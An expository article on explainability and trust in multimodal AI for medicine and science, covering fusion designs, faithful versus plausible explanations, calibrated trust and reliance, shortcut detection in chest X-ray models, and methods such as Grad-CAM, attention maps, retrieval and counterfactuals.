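# Explainability and trust in multimodal AI for science and medicine

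## Multimodal models, their explanations, and what trust means

A multimodal model is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that combines two or more types of input to produce one output. Each type of input, such as an image, a clinical note, a blood test or a gene sequence, is called a modality. Medicine has always combined different types of information. A consultation usually starts with the patient's own account and a physical examination, and blood tests, scans, tissue samples or genetic tests may follow. Banerji, Shah and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clinicians must participate in the development of multimodal AI* that clinicians rarely base a decision on one of these alone. The most familiar kind of multimodal model is the vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text.

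Many of these models come with explanations, which are accounts in pictures or words of how the model reached its output. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) observes that researchers on explainable AI often give trust as a main reason for their work. But an explanation can gain people's trust without accurately describing the model, and this can happen in more ways when a model takes several kinds of input.

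### How a model combines its inputs

A model first turns each input into a list of numbers, its features. Designs differ mainly in when the lists from different modalities meet.

Early fusion joins the lists end to end and passes the result to a single classifier, the component that picks a label. Banerji and colleagues compare it to a clinical team that summarises the blood results, scans and tissue slides before learning the question, and must then answer from the summary without the originals. Anything the team left out of the summary is lost. If an input is missing, someone must also estimate its values to complete the joined list.

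Late fusion uses a separate model for each modality. Each model outputs a probability for every possible diagnosis, and a rule then merges the probabilities. In *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues (2026) write the usual rule as a weighted sum, which multiplies each model's probability by a fixed weight, adds the results, and chooses the diagnosis with the highest total. In the clinical analogy, three doctors each see one type of evidence and, without conferring, report only a diagnosis and how certain they are. If the patient never had a biopsy, the other two doctors can still report. The drawback is that no doctor can use the scan to help interpret the biopsy.

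Cross-attention is a form of intermediate fusion, which mixes the modalities earlier, while the model is still computing its features. Given an X-ray and a note, for example, the model computes a list of numbers called a query for each small patch of the X-ray, and a list called a key for each word of the note. It compares each query with every key and gives large weights to the words whose keys match closely. It then adds a weighted mixture of information from the words to the numbers that represent the patch. As a result, the numbers for a patch of lung may differ depending on whether the note mentions a fever. Of the fusion designs, cross-attention is most like a team that has all the evidence, knows the question and can talk, but it usually needs more data and computing power than the others.

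Papers use these labels more loosely than the definitions suggest. *VHealth-MFusion* (Alsalamah, Althenayan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for remote diagnosis that combines a chest X-ray with 632 structured clinical variables covering demographics, vital signs, symptoms and laboratory findings. It sorts patients into normal, bacterial pneumonia and four viral categories. One network processes the image, another processes the clinical variables, and a further layer joins the features from both. The paper calls this late fusion, but the system doesn't fit the definition above because it joins features rather than finished predictions. Anyone explaining such a system should check what it combines rather than rely on the label.

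*AION-1* (Parker, Lanusse and colleagues, 2025) provides a much larger-scale scientific example from astronomy, a family of models that take images of galaxies, spectra of stars and galaxies (records of how an object's light divides by wavelength) and single measured values such as brightness. A converter for each type of data turns measurements into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, like words. One transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, then processes all the tokens together. It is trained to predict hidden tokens from some of the object's other tokens, and so learns how a galaxy's image relates to its spectrum. The training data include more than 200 million observations and cover 39 modalities, counting individual measured properties as modalities.

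According to *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), such a model is attractive because an astronomer can use it to estimate a property from whichever measurement is available. This flexibility also makes the estimate harder to explain, because when an image and a spectrum are both available, the estimate alone does not show which of them it came from.

### Why combination makes explanation harder

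A hypothetical hospital system takes one chest X-ray and a short clinical note and outputs whether the patient has pneumonia. *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis* (Sruthy and Navamani, 2026) explains that doctors typically diagnose pneumonia caught outside hospital from symptoms and chest imaging together. Neither is enough by itself. Consolidation, the white area on the film where fluid or cells have filled the lung's air spaces, can have other causes, and many people with a fever and a cough have clear lungs.

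Now take a patient whose X-ray shows a white patch and whose note mentions fever and cough. The system gives this patient a pneumonia score of 0.70. Here are three invented models that all do the same, with the scores they would give if one or both findings were absent.

| Model | Neither finding | White patch only | Fever and cough only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding model | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
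| Note-only model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Joint model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

In the adding model, each finding adds 0.30 to the score regardless of the other input. In the note-only model, the X-ray makes no difference. In the joint model, either finding alone barely changes the score, and nearly all of the rise occurs when both appear together. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes between additive contributions from single modalities and cross-modal interactions. One simple measure of the interaction is the score with both findings, minus the two single-finding scores, plus the score with neither. This is 0.70 − 0.15 − 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.50 for the joint model and zero for the other two.

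Late fusion that takes a weighted sum of separate predictions always has an interaction of zero on this measure, so it cannot behave like the joint model. Its arithmetic also shows how much each modality contributed. Cross-attention can produce any of the three patterns, and the output does not show which one occurred.

Nawaz and colleagues argue for multimodal models with a related inequality: the probability of a disease given all the modalities is generally not the product of its probabilities given each one. The inequality is true, but it does not show that the modalities interact. The product would be wrong even if the X-ray and the note were independent pieces of evidence, because multiplying the two probabilities counts the disease's background frequency twice. And even though several inputs carry more information than one, a particular model may not use them jointly.

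Most explanation methods were designed for a single modality, and Agarwal (2025) argues in *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* that researchers should stop applying them piecemeal to multimodal models. For the pneumonia system, this piecemeal approach produces a coloured map over the X-ray and a copy of the note with important words highlighted. All three models in the table could yield the same two pictures, one with a bright patch on the lung and the other with "fever" and "cough" in yellow. Neither picture can show that the patch mattered only because of the fever, or that it did not matter.

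### Convincing, and true of the model

The coloured map is a heatmap, also called a saliency map. It is a form of attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Heatmaps like this one are post-hoc explanations, which come from a separate method, or a further request to the model, after the model has produced its output. An interpretable-by-design model needs no separate explanation because its own computation passes through steps a person can read.

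A post-hoc explanation can fail in a way that is hard to see, because its faithfulness and plausibility vary independently. Faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what the model computed, and plausibility is how convincing it is to a reader.

Agarwal gives an example very close to the running one. A model takes a chest X-ray and a clinical report and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. The heatmap highlights regions of the lung and the text highlighter marks symptoms in the report, roughly as a doctor would expect. But the model based its answer on the phrase "common cold" in the report and did not use the X-ray, on which a clinician found no sign of pneumonia. Agarwal offers this as an illustration, so it isn't evidence of how often explanations mislead in this way, but it does show how they can. Many heatmaps rank the regions of an image against one another, so some region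 always comes top, even when the whole image hardly affected the answer.

The explanation is plausible but unfaithful. It leads the clinician to believe that the system's reading of the film supports the note, when the system has only repeated the note, so she counts one piece of evidence as two. She would be making the same mistake even if the patient turned out to have pneumonia, because a correct answer does not make its explanation faithful.

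An explanation that looks wrong but is faithful to the model can still be useful. Suppose the heatmap for another patient highlights a hospital's marker in the corner of the film, because the hospital that uses this marker sends in sicker patients. The marker is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the data but has no valid link to the condition. A radiologist would find the heatmap absurd, but if it is faithful, it has exposed a serious fault in the model. A developer who switched to a method with more sensible-looking maps would be hiding that fault.

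A vision-language model can explain its output in a fluent paragraph about the right lower lung, or in a chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning it writes before or with its answer. The fluency of these explanations doesn't show whether the image affected the output.

Usage of these words varies a little. In the abstract of a later talk, *Towards Trustworthy Multimodal AI Systems*, Agarwal defines plausibility as whether people make better decisions with the explanation. That is a further and harder question than whether the explanation persuades them. An explanation may completely persuade a clinician without improving her decisions, or may make them worse.

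### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the system, regardless of what anyone thinks of it. Reliance is a behaviour. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical AI by accepting its predictions.

Jacovi and colleagues tie trust to a contract, a stated or assumed behaviour that the user expects of the model. A person trusts a model with respect to a contract if she believes the model will satisfy it and accepts the risk that it may not. If she has nothing to lose, there is no trust. The model is trustworthy with respect to the contract if it can satisfy it. On this account, the question "do you trust the system?" is incomplete unless it specifies a contract. The note-only model might well satisfy the contract "right about nine adults in ten at this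 hospital" but not the contract "the answer takes the X-ray into account". A radiologist who treats it as a second pair of eyes on the film is relying on the second contract, which the model cannot satisfy.

Trust is warranted, in their terms, when the system's trustworthiness causes it. They propose testing this by changing how good the model is and seeing whether trust changes too. Suppose engineers damaged the part of the pneumonia system that processes images without telling the doctors. If the doctors stayed just as confident because the screen still showed a tidy coloured patch over the lung, their confidence came from the screen. This kind of trust can be unwarranted even when the model is good, but it causes problems only when the model gets worse and the user has no warning.

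Warranted trust can be extrinsic or intrinsic. Extrinsic trust rests on the model's observed behaviour, such as its results on test cases, and is warranted only to the extent that those cases resemble future patients. Intrinsic trust rests on the model's reasoning. It requires that the user understands how the model actually reached its answer and that this process fits what she regards as good reasoning. Explanations are mostly meant to build intrinsic trust, but a plausible but unfaithful explanation shows the user reasoning that she approves of and that the model did not use. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to clinicians and adds that, in practice, intrinsic trust requires a clinician who can interpret what the model's features mean.

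The goal should therefore be appropriate trust rather than as much trust as possible, as Kelly and colleagues argue, drawing on an earlier review. People misuse a system when they trust it more than it deserves, and leave a good tool unused when they trust it too little. Jacovi and colleagues also count warranted distrust as a success, because a user who knows where a flawed model fails can still get some value from it. A good explanation of the note-only model, for example, should make the radiologist trust it less.

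Reliance does not simply follow from trust. A doctor may doubt the system but accept its answer anyway at the end of a long shift, or trust it but ignore its answer because the case is obvious to her. (Jacovi and colleagues use "reliance" only for trust in things to which nobody attributes intent, such as a stool, but the behavioural sense is the one that matters in a clinic.) Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong.

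Trust and appropriate reliance can move in opposite directions. In a hypothetical example, the pneumonia system gives the right yes-or-no answer for 90 of 100 patients. Without an explanation, a doctor accepts 86 of the 90 right answers and overrides 7 of the 10 wrong ones, so she makes 7 errors by rejecting 4 right answers and accepting 3 wrong ones. The hospital then adds an explanation that is equally persuasive whether the system is right or wrong. She now accepts 89 of the right answers and 9 of the wrong ones, and makes 10 errors, as many as the system would have made without her. If the hospital measured only her trust, it would wrongly conclude that the explanation had helped.

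## Deciding what an explanation is for

A hospital should decide what an explanation is for before it builds or buys one, because an explanation that serves one purpose well may be useless for another. The usual reason given for wanting explanations is that people can supervise a system better if they see why it gave its answer. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, gives several reasons, including patient safety, catching errors, calibrating trust and professional accountability.

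### The argument from explanation to oversight

For a clinician with one patient in front of her, the argument has three steps:

1. The explanation shows her what the model used to reach its output.
2. She can judge whether that was a sound basis for the output.
3. She therefore accepts the output when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong.

Each step needs its own evidence. A survey in which doctors call the explanations clear and helpful supports none of them.

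Showing that an explanation reports what the model used requires an experiment on the model, such as blanking out a white patch that a heatmap marks and checking whether the pneumonia score falls. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) give two reasons not to assume that an explanation is accurate. A typical post-hoc method fits a second, simpler model to the original's predictions, and the two models must disagree on some inputs or they would be the same. Changing a few pixels can also produce a very different explanation of nearly the same image. Babic and colleagues say such methods give users "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works.

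Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, take the point further. Suppose a second program produces a heatmap to explain a model that detects skin cancer. The doctor now needs a reason to believe the second program, whose workings she can't follow either. This is a good objection to believing a heatmap because it looks clear, but it is weaker once someone has tested the heatmaps. If they reliably predict how the model's output changes when parts of the image are removed, she has grounds to believe them, much as she believes a thermometer without knowing how it works.

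Judging whether a model's basis for a prediction is sound takes medical knowledge, and the answer depends on the decision. In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted death from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than the general population. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals typically sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment lowered their death rate. The pattern is a sound basis for predicting who will die under usual care but a dangerous one for deciding who needs intensive care. A faithful explanation would look the same in both uses. Evidence that explanations help with this judgment therefore has to come from people who understand the decision. Researchers should show them explanations of models already known to be sound or flawed, and test whether they can tell which is which.

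Correctly judging the basis for an answer does not establish whether the answer is right. A model may combine the white patch and the fever as a doctor would and still be wrong, because the patch is a tumour and the fever comes from flu. A model that relies on a shortcut, such as the hospital's marker, will often be right. A doctor who accepted every output with a sensible basis and rejected all the others would therefore accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones. The only direct evidence for the last step is a count of her right and wrong decisions. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) recommends comparing people's performance with and without the explanation while keeping the AI's predictions the same. It proposes measuring how often people catch errors, how appropriately they accept or reject the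 advice, and how much time and effort they need.

### Five purposes and their tests

Stan and colleagues also want every evaluation to specify the user, the task and the decision the explanation should support. The table specifies all three for five common purposes and gives each purpose a test that an explanation could fail.

| Purpose | User and decision | Test of success |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one case | A clinician decides whether to accept this output for this patient | With the same AI outputs, clinicians who see the explanation make fewer errors in accepting and rejecting them than clinicians who don't |
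| Finding shortcuts before deployment | A developer or hospital decides whether to release the model | Auditors who don't know which models contain a planted shortcut pick out the flawed ones and clear the sound ones |
| Investigating an error | A safety team decides what to repair | Changing the suspected cause corrects the output, and the repair prevents similar errors in new cases |
| Informing or answering a patient | A patient decides on treatment, or contests a decision | The patient can say what part the AI played and which facts counted, and can spot a wrong fact about herself |
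| Suggesting a scientific hypothesis | A researcher decides which experiment to run | Experiments or new data that don't involve the model confirm these hypotheses more often than ones chosen without the explanation |

How much error is acceptable in an explanation depends on its purpose. An auditor may have weeks, thousands of cases and permission to experiment on the model, so she can use explanations that are often wrong if they sometimes suggest a fault worth testing. Scientists can also test what an explanation suggests, and Babic and colleagues accept post-hoc explanations as a source of testable hypotheses. A clinician has a few minutes and a single explanation, with no experiment to check it before she decides, so she needs it to be more reliable.

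An explanation for a patient may have little to do with the model. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor discussing treatment needs to explain what the options would mean for the patient, but doesn't need to explain the algorithm. If a system ranks treatments by how long patients survive, the top-ranked treatment may be wrong for someone who mainly wants to suffer less. That patient needs to know that other treatments exist and what their risks are, which a heatmap wouldn't show.

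### Searching for shortcuts

The best-known success for explanations concerns the second purpose in the table. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, examined the kind of model that many groups had recently published for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They followed the usual method, taking 112,120 images without COVID-19 from a single American hospital and 408 images with COVID-19 from scientific publications and websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore perfectly separate images with COVID-19 from those without, even if it had nothing to do with disease.

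The models did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues used heatmaps to look for the cause. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows drawn on it, and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers also used generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, to make X-rays without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and the reverse. The networks changed the whiteness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the borders.

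The researchers still only suspected which image features the models were using, so they tested the side markers by swapping them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. Swapping in a marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of disease, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the models used how patients were positioned.

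DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, but their evidence supports a narrower claim. They already had strong reasons for suspicion because performance dropped at other hospitals and the data had an obvious defect. They used the explanations to decide where to look and the swaps to prove what they found. But the explanations also helped reveal a shortcut present at both the original and new hospitals, which a test at the new one could miss. Patient positioning differed between the sick and the healthy in the Spanish data too, so a model that used it would keep some of its apparent accuracy there.

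Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked how well explanations work when nobody already suspects a particular shortcut. They planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what the explanations should reveal. In one set of hand X-rays, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They trained other models on images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the shortcut to an image switched its answer to the linked category more than 85% of the time, and as sound if every shortcut did so less than 10% of the time.

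They tried three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, concept activation (which measures how sensitive a model is to a concept defined by the user's example images), and rankings of the training images that most influenced an answer. Heatmaps did fairly well when the auditor knew about a visible shortcut and chose images containing it. For the hand X-rays with tags, the flawed model's maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marked only the tag, on a scale where unrelated images score close to zero. But the sound model's maps scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on the same images, because they highlighted the tag even though the model did not use it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

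The researchers also gave explanations to 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, and asked how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had not been warned about shortcuts gave the flawed model a median of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 whichever explanation they saw, so the explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. Some of this caution was indiscriminate, since the ranked training images also lowered the median for the sound model from 4 to 3. Among participants who had been warned, only those shown concept activation rejected the flawed model, giving it a median of 2.

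These participants were judging dogs, so the result may not carry over to radiologists reading chest X-rays. Still, the study directly tested whether people can tell from an explanation what a model was relying on, and mostly they could not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general verdict and proposes a way to compare how well all kinds of explanation reveal shortcuts the user doesn't know about. It claims only that some post-hoc explanations "may be effective" at revealing them.

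The COVID-19 study and the planted-shortcut experiments are more compatible than their conclusions suggest. Side markers, like the hospital tag, are visible, and DeGrave and colleagues had reason to look for them. An explanation can help confirm a suspicion about a visible shortcut, but the suspicion usually has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of the data or a failure at another hospital. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing images that contain the suspected feature and computing the heatmap for the answer that the feature should favour. Because this test gives false alarms on sound models, the auditor should then remove or swap the feature and check whether the output changes.

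Someone looking for shortcuts may also do better to examine the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each detect a single property, such as the sharpness of an image. If such a network can separate X-rays with COVID-19 from those without, the data contain that shortcut. The method found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. It can find diffuse differences that heatmaps miss, but someone must first think of the property to test.

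### Trust that rests on performance

Several critics doubt that explanations should carry this weight at all. They would base trust on evidence that the model works.

Durán and Jongsma call their version computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a model's output if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. She doesn't have to see inside the process. If a system calculates chemotherapy doses, for example, she needs evidence that its doses are usually right. This evidence can come from checks against known solutions and experimental data, tests of whether the results depend on a quirk of the model, the model's record of success and failure elsewhere, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma also count transparency as an indicator of reliability, but they object to making it the foundation of trust.

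Believing an output is different from deciding how to act on it. Suppose a reliable system predicts that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Two doctors believe the prediction and want to be safe, but one gives antibiotics at once, while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the infection may never develop. They can't determine which risk to take from the system's reliability or from an explanation of the model.

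Babic and colleagues apply similar reasoning to regulation. They want regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ask how a system performs when its intended users operate it, and to put more weight on clinical trials for higher-risk devices. A rule that every model must be explainable could exclude the more accurate ones in fields such as imaging and genetics, where simple approximations fit badly. They also suggest letting users change the inputs and watch the output. They present this as an alternative to explanation, but for a multimodal model it can serve the same purpose. A radiologist who replaced the white patch with clear lung would see the note-only model's score stay at 0.70, and would learn that the model she was using as a second reader had not used the film.

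Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) address the first purpose in the table in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that current methods are unlikely to deliver trust, transparency or protection from bias in decisions about individual patients. They don't reject explanations for every purpose. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports a talk by Ghassemi, explanations should be used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. This use fits the evidence from the COVID-19 models better, but the planted-shortcut experiments give reason for caution about audits too.

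### The comparison with drugs

Defenders of this view often compare AI with medicines. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue should leave less cancer to return. Trials showed that the theory was false. Babic and colleagues add that many physicians know little even about the trials behind an approved drug. They trust the drug because the FDA has approved it and other experts examine and use it.

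The comparison with drugs shows that a person can have good reason to trust something without knowing how it works. Whether she has good reason to trust a particular model depends on whether anyone has tested it as thoroughly as a drug. When Babic and colleagues wrote, manufacturers had brought most medical AI devices to the US market by showing that each was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. A doctor who trusts such a device as she would an approved drug is assuming that it is backed by similar evidence, which may not exist.

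Drug trial results also carry over to new hospitals more easily than those from a model's trial, because a tablet contains the same molecule everywhere, even though patients respond to it differently. A model's input changes with the scanner, the hospital's protocols and the way its doctors write notes, and even a letter in the corner of an X-ray can make a model fail. Multimodal models may also have missing inputs. A trial in which every patient had both an X-ray and a full note provides little evidence about how the model performs for patients who have only one. A model therefore needs to be checked again when it moves to a new hospital, and understanding what it relies on would help the hospital decide which changes to worry about.

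### This patient, and reasons for a decision

Supporters of explanation reply that average accuracy does not tell a clinician how reliable a system is for a particular patient. Suppose the pneumonia system is right for 90 of 100 patients. The X-ray and the note agree for 80 of them, and the system is right for 76 of those. They conflict for the other 20, and it is right for only 14. The overall figure of 90% would mislead a doctor whose patient has a fever but a clear X-ray, because the system is right in only 70% of cases where the two conflict.

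Better validation can answer part of this by reporting accuracy separately for such groups, but it can't cover every possible group, and the groups soon become too small to measure. An explanation might help by revealing that conflict between the inputs matters, but to get the 70% she needs the results for similar patients or a well-tested estimate of the model's uncertainty. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* treats uncertainty estimates as a complement to explanations, because they address how reliable a prediction is but not why the model made it.

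High accuracy can also obscure the fact that a model's correct predictions only repeat what doctors already suspect. In *Beyond Explainability* (2026), Hackstadt, a student ethics intern at Santa Clara University, describes an investigation of a sepsis model from the company Epic. The model performed worse than the company claimed, and it relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test.

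Accountability raises a different problem, because a patient who is harmed, or doesn't get a treatment, may reasonably ask for reasons. Durán and Jongsma argue that doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of their argument compelling but still see grounds for fear, and point to the gap between a justified belief and a justified action. The MRI comparison seems right for responsibility in general, but a doctor also has to give true reasons for her own decision. If she tells a patient that the system's reading of the film confirmed the diagnosis, and the system used only the note, her reason is false however accurate the system is. To avoid this, she needs to know which inputs affected the answer, but she doesn't need a full account of the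 model.

Babic and colleagues doubt that a post-hoc explanation can provide accountability, because it is only an approximation and can mislead an investigation. They accept that some decisions need reasons that people can inspect in advance. If a system uses predicted kidney damage to allocate scarce dialysis machines, they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate. Rudin, whom Durán and Jongsma criticise on this point, would go further and exclude black-box models from medicine.

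### Positions in 2025 and 2026

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits the criticisms of explainable AI and defends a place for explanations. Kelly and colleagues interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic. Seeing which answers counted for and against a prediction helped the psychologists trust the model, but they also wanted continuing data on how well it worked. They would rely on it only for low-risk tasks such as screening patients before an interview.

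Hackstadt puts rigorous validation first and interpretable models second, and would allow post-hoc explanations only for audits of a whole model, never to explain an individual prediction to a patient. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* encourages radiologists to look at explanations case by case, but as a tool for oversight, not as proof that a prediction is correct. It warns that when two methods disagree, a doctor should not choose one because it matches her intuition. Stan and colleagues want researchers to treat accuracy, faithfulness, users' understanding and benefit to patients as separate properties, and not to take evidence for one as evidence for another.

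The sharpest remaining disagreement is about checking single cases. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, accepts that post hoc explanations only approximate the model. It argues that they can still improve users' working understanding, help clinicians justify their decisions and make clinicians and AI more accurate together. The first test in the table would show whether the accuracy claim is true.

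## Choosing a kind of explanation

Each kind of explanation suits a particular question about a model's output. A heatmap is meant to show where in an image the evidence lay, and a counterfactual is meant to show what would have to change for the output to change. Most explanations are post hoc, so a hospital can add them to a system it already owns. Concept bottleneck models and prototype models are interpretable by design, so a developer has to choose them before training begins.

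### Grad-CAM

Radiologists see heatmaps more often than any other kind of explanation. A common way to produce one is Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016). They designed it for convolutional networks, which pass an image through layers of small pattern detectors called channels. In the last of these layers, each channel produces a coarse grid of numbers (14 by 14 in some of the networks they used) showing how strongly its pattern appears at each place in the image.

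Grad-CAM first works out how much each channel matters to the answer. Let y be the model's raw pneumonia score, before the model converts it to a probability, and let Aₖ(i, j) be the value of channel k at position (i, j). The gradient of y with respect to that value is how fast the score would rise if the value rose slightly. The weight of the channel is the average of its gradients over all Z positions in the grid:

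αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The method then multiplies each channel by its weight, adds the channels together, and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose there are only two channels. One responds to white areas and has a weight of 0.4, and the other responds to sharp rib edges and has a weight of −0.2. Over the white patch their values are 5 and 2, so the total is 0.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.6. Over clear lung their values are 1 and 4, so the total is −0.4, which the method sets to zero. Software then stretches the grid of totals to the size of the X-ray and colours it.

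Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values to keep only the regions that support the chosen answer, since regions with negative values probably support a different one. In a clinic, this hides useful information, because a region that counted against pneumonia looks the same as one that had no effect.

The method also works on models that take an image and some text, but the gradients measure how sensitive the score is to the image given that particular text. In the joint model, the white patch raises the score by 0.55 if the note mentions fever and cough, and by only 0.05 if it doesn't. If the software rescales every map so that its highest value gets the brightest colour, the two maps could look identical. The unscaled values would be more informative, and for the note-only model they would all be zero.

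Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that a heatmap shows where a network finds its evidence but not how it uses that evidence. In her example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog. Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to produce different maps for different answers, and it does so for their photograph of a cat and a dog. A radiologist can check whether the maps differ for her patient only if the screen also shows one for a competing diagnosis.

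The map must also come from the model that gave the answer. In *Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models*, Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues (2026) computed Grad-CAM maps from a DenseNet-121 network and gave summary statistics of the maps to a separate vision-language model as extra evidence. That use is legitimate, but displaying the maps beside the vision-language model's answer would be misleading, because they explain DenseNet-121's output.

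Heatmaps attribute a model's output to regions of a single image. Other attribution methods, such as Shapley values, compare whole inputs by dividing credit for the output among the X-ray, the note and anything else the model received.

### Attention maps

Many newer models are transformers, which compute attention weights while producing an answer. The weights are therefore available without extra computation, and it's easy to colour the X-ray or the note by how much weight each part received.

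A large attention weight doesn't make an input important. In cross-attention, the weight sets how much of a word's information enters the mixture, but the effect on the answer also depends on what that information is and how later layers use it. Suppose an image patch of lung gives "fever" a weight of 0.7 and "cough" a weight of 0.3. If the later layers don't use what "fever" contributes, deleting the word will barely change the score. The weight on "fever" can also mislead because, after the first few layers, the numbers stored at that word's position contain information from nearby words, which may include the "no" in "no fever". Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) notes in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that people often treat attention weights as the causes of a prediction, despite strong evidence that they do not in general reflect how the model decides.

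A transformer has attention maps at many layers, so getting a single map requires combining them. *MATEX*, by Imran, Lee and Lee (2026), takes a weighted sum of the maps from all layers, with the weight of layer l proportional to exp(τl), so a positive τ favours the deeper layers. It then combines the result with gradient-based maps, one of which also uses the radiology report. If the report mentions the left lower lung, for example, the method multiplies the gradients in that area by a factor that peaks at between 1.5 and 3.5.

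Imran and colleagues present this as an advantage. When the report describes an opacity in the left lower lung but the model's raw map highlights the middle of the chest, the adjustment shifts the map towards the lung. This makes the map more plausible without changing the model, and could hide from an auditor that the model was using the wrong part of the film. The adjustment may also favour the wrong lung. Their example coordinates place the "right apex" in the right half of the picture, but radiologists conventionally display a chest film with the patient's right side on the left, so the sides would be swapped unless the software mirrors the films first.

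Some designs build attention more firmly into the computation. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025) used an attention gate to combine features from two networks, one for the whole image and one for local detail. Both networks take the same image as input, so the system is not multimodal in the sense used here. The gate improved accuracy on MRI scans for a group of muscle diseases. But tests of the maps and reviews by seven expert radiologists still found gaps in anatomical precision and clinical usefulness. Only five of the 1,371 scans had an expert's outline to compare with the maps, so the researchers also used a set of breast ultrasound images with every lesion outlined.

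### Similar cases

A radiologist who is unsure about a film may think back to earlier patients, and a retrieval system shows her some. It compares the list of numbers that a network has computed for the new patient with the stored lists for past patients, then displays the few patients whose lists are closest, with their diagnoses.

These cases can be quite revealing if they are found using the last layer of the pneumonia system itself. For the note-only model, the closest patients would nearly all have a fever and a cough, but some of their X-rays would be white and others clear, so an observant radiologist might realise that the X-ray made no difference to the model's output. If a separate image-search network finds the cases, they reflect that network's measure of similarity and reveal nothing about the pneumonia system.

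Retrieval doesn't show what the cases have in common, so the radiologist would have to work that out for herself. Two patients may be matched because both have consolidation or because both had their films taken on the same scanner. In an ordinary network, the retrieved patients also played no direct part in computing the answer. A search returns its closest matches even for a patient unlike anyone in the archive, which is one reason *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* tells radiologists to check that the reference cases represent the relevant patient population.

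### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would produce a different output. Rudin's example is a person who was refused a loan but would have got it with $1,000 less debt. If a model classes a mammogram as high risk, the explanation might be a version of the image with a smaller or smoother lesion, which the model classes as low risk.

Suppose the hospital treats a pneumonia score of 0.50 or more as positive. Removing the white patch lowers the adding model's score from 0.70 to 0.40 and the joint model's to 0.15, so both answers change. The note-only model's answer stays the same. But the radiologist needs the scores to tell the adding model from the joint model, because their yes-or-no answers are the same.

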